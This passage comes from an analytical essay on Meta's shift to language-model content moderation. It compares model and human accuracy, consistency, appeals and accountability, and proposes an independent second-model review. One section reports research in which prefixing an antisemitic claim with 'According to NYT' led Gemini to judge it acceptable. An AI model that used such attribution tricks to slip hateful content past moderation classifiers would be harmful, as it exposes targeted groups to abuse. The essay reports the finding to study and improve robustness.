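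The comparison depends just as much on the human reviewer's working conditions. A model can outperform a contractor who has 18 seconds and no caption much more easily than someone who has five minutes and all the facts. heise reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. Those decisions cover only people who appealed, so the models may have learned little from wrongful removals that users did not contest.

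Finally, errors can increase even when the error rate falls. If cheap automation leads Meta to remove twice as many posts, it will make 74% more wrongful removals even with a 13% lower error rate.

### Independent comparisons

In one recent outside test, Majumdar and colleagues collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky. Two researchers independently judged each post against the platform's rules, and a third settled disagreements. One quarter of the posts were a random sample of everything on the platform. On that sample, four leading models given the full policy compared with Bluesky's own moderation as follows.

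| System | Share of flagged posts that broke the rules | Share of violations found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Bluesky's system | 100% | 12% |

The researchers emphasise F1, a measure that combines the two columns. Gemini scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system 0.22. But the sample contained only about two dozen violations. The percentages imply that Gemini found about 16 of them and wrongly flagged about 13 innocent posts, while Bluesky's system found three and wrongly flagged none. The choice between them therefore depends on whether one worries more about missed abuse or wrongful removals.

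Bluesky's system isn't a fair measure of human judgement either. Software applies its labels for sexual and graphic material, while people apply those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Bluesky may have missed most violations because no moderator saw them. The test therefore shows that language models could find much more prohibited material, but not that they judge a given post better than a moderator who reads it.

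Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025), who work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, made a more direct comparison in *AI vs. Human Moderators*. Professional reviewers and several models classified 1,500 videos for risks such as drugs, injury and military conflict. The professionals were more accurate, especially on nuanced material. The result may overstate the professionals' advantage, because professional reviewers at the same company also supplied the answers counted as correct. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind those available now.

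Their videos covered about a dozen languages, but six of these, led by English and Arabic, accounted for more than 95%. The other languages had about 70 videos in total, far too few to measure accuracy in any one of them. Meta's claim about languages therefore lacks good evidence for the languages where that evidence matters most.

Models can also perform poorly for minority groups within a major language. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it about themselves with affection or pride. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested whether models recognise this. WildGuard, a model for screening chatbot conversations, had an accuracy of 37% and correctly identified none of the reclaimed uses. Other systems often recognised the reclaimed use but still tended to treat the post as hateful or toxic. Adding more context to the prompt may not help in those cases, because the systems had already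 identified the relevant fact but didn't give it the right weight.

### Consistency and small changes in wording

A model can apply the same prompt to a million posts without fatigue or mood affecting its decisions. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, 95–96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers gave it more or less of the policy.

That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most decisions are easy. If a model flags 60 of 1,000 posts under a short policy and only 30 of those 60 under a long one, 3% of its decisions change, but it acts against half as many people. The researchers found that the detailed rules roughly halved the rate at which models flagged posts. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has much of the power that system designers had in the Dutch agencies.

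Two models can also apply the same policy differently. When Gemma and Qwen disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. Some apparent model errors therefore come from ambiguity in the rules, which replacing the model with a person would not remove.

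A small change to a post can also reverse the result. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and an antisemitic claim that Jews own nearly every major American television channel. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech, but as acceptable when the researchers added "According to NYT" to the front. When they attributed the claim to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, Gemini again classified it as hate speech.

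Keydar and colleagues see this as systematic sensitivity to context, much like a judge's discretion. The source of a claim can matter, since a newspaper may report a conspiracy theory in order to expose it. But anyone can type "According to NYT", and nothing in the prompt showed that the newspaper had said it. Gemini's rationale for accepting that version was that it made a claim about ownership without expressing hatred. That was also true of the other two versions, so the rationale doesn't explain the difference, a weakness it shares with other reasons that a model generates. Three prompts can't show how often this happens, but a platform could easily test thousands of such pairs before relying on a model.

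The article's larger argument is about the gap between written rules and their enforcement. Platforms have made their policies more specific, partly so that users can predict the result. But a language model applies those policies through millions of patterns learned in training, which Keydar and colleagues call "rules by the millions". Nobody can list those patterns or say which of them decided a case. A platform could train a model to follow its rules more literally, but the model would then lose some of the sensitivity to context that made it attractive.

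### The Oversight Board's consultation

The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded to Meta's announcement within days. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including those for different cultures and conflict zones, and called for independent oversight during the change.

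The Oversight Board opened a public consultation on 1 October 2026. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board has early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's new system and will use what it learns to write guidance for the whole industry. The Board asked how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how well models handle languages with little training data, and how outsiders should audit them.

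The Board had not published its report by early December, by which time Meta had already replaced much of its human review. The Board's access could make the report unusually well informed, but outsiders may be unable to check some of its conclusions because that access is confidential.

Coded language can be hard to moderate. In a public comment, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video that celebrated the Holocaust and used a juice box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds similar. A model able to recognise this code could find it in any number of posts, including ones where a moderator unfamiliar with it would take the emoji literally. But people invent new codes to avoid detection, and somebody has to notice each one before a model can be relied on to recognise it.

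### The case for an answerable person

Some people think that discretion requires a human being, so a more accurate model would not satisfy them. Their argument has three parts of unequal strength.

Unlike a model, a human reviewer can answer for a decision: she can explain what she was thinking, admit a mistake and lose her job if she was careless. A model's written rationale may not describe what produced the result. But users almost never learn who reviewed their post, and a contractor with a quota has little control over the rules or the time allowed. Wagner and Green both warn that such a reviewer may be there mainly to take the blame. It would be more useful to hold the company responsible for every decision its model makes, as Australian business names law treats a computer's decision as the agency's own.

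A person can also listen, as Lord Reid required of officials. A language model does this better than a fixed online form, since it can read an argument that no designer anticipated and change its answer. It is uncertain whether it does so for good reasons. It might accept an appeal that cites an invented but respectable-sounding source, or reject an honest one written awkwardly in a second language. People make both mistakes too, so only a comparison of models and people on real appeals could settle this.

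The argument is strongest where the policy itself is wrong. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation includes deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values, and that a model trained on past language "can only look backward". Keydar and colleagues similarly say that models work from statistical patterns and do not weigh competing values as a person can. If the rule on racist abuse had no exception for people who condemn it, a model applying the rule would correctly remove the bus video, but a thoughtful reviewer might ask her manager why the rule punishes the victim's sister.

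A platform could tell its model to report cases where the policy seems to produce an unfair result, and today's models could probably identify many of them. People with the authority to change the policy would still have to read those reports and take responsibility for any change they make.

### The case for a good machine decision

The alternative to a model is usually a contractor who clears hundreds of cases a shift and may not know the user's language, rather than a thoughtful reviewer with plenty of time. If a model is right more often, treats similar users alike and answers in seconds, most people whose holiday photo was wrongly removed would be better off with the model. They want the photo back, and a slower or less accurate human decision does little for their dignity.

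This argument works only if people can also contest the result. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 responses to an Australian proposal for ethical principles on AI. The respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but they saw it as a way to protect individuals and thought it required the same processes as challenging a human decision. The paper concludes that people need a way to object and a process for reviewing the decision, as well as an explanation.

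One advantage of machine decisions is that an auditor can resubmit a post as often as necessary, changing one fact each time. This test would not work on a human moderator, who would remember the post. It requires the platform to let outsiders use the same model and prompt that it uses itself.

Whether a model should make the decision depends largely on what is at stake. For a single post, a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8.7% may be a good enough reason to prefer the model. That average matters less to someone falsely accused of sharing images of child abuse, because their case may be the kind that the model gets wrong. That person needs someone who can look at evidence from outside the platform, such as a police report about a hacked account, and who has the authority to restore the account. A model could help gather the evidence, but an employee should make the decision and the company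 should take responsibility for it. The DSA already provides part of this protection by banning platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means.

### An independent automated second review

One proposal combines the two approaches. After the first system removes a post, a second model would check the decision without waiting for the user to complain, and a person would review the case if the two disagreed.

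A platform that removes 100,000 posts and is wrong about 9% of them, roughly Facebook's recent rate, makes 9,000 mistakes. If a second model flags 70% of those mistakes and 5% of the correct removals for human review, reviewers receive 10,850 cases, of which 6,300, or 58%, are mistakes. They would find mistakes more than six times as often as they would by checking removals at random.

This works well only if the second model is independent of the first. If it misses most of the same mistakes as the first and catches only 20% of them overall, it finds 1,800 and leaves 7,200 in place. Those 1,800 are still four times as many as appeals would reveal if 5% of the wrongly treated users complained. The second review also helps people who would never have appealed, which improving the appeal process cannot do.

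A model from a different developer, trained on different data, would probably be more independent of the first model than a newer version of it would be. It shouldn't see the first model's decision or rationale, which might sway it, and it should see anything the first model ignored, such as the caption. Otherwise the platform is only repeating the process with the same inputs, which was the Oversight Board's complaint. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues found that two models from different companies usually gave a post the same label, though often because both were right.

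Someone other than the platform should also choose the second model and set its threshold for objecting. A platform that did both could reduce its workload by picking a model that rarely disagreed. A regulator or a certified dispute body could do this instead, and could have people check a random sample of the cases where the models agreed, since reviewers would otherwise never see a mistake that both models make.
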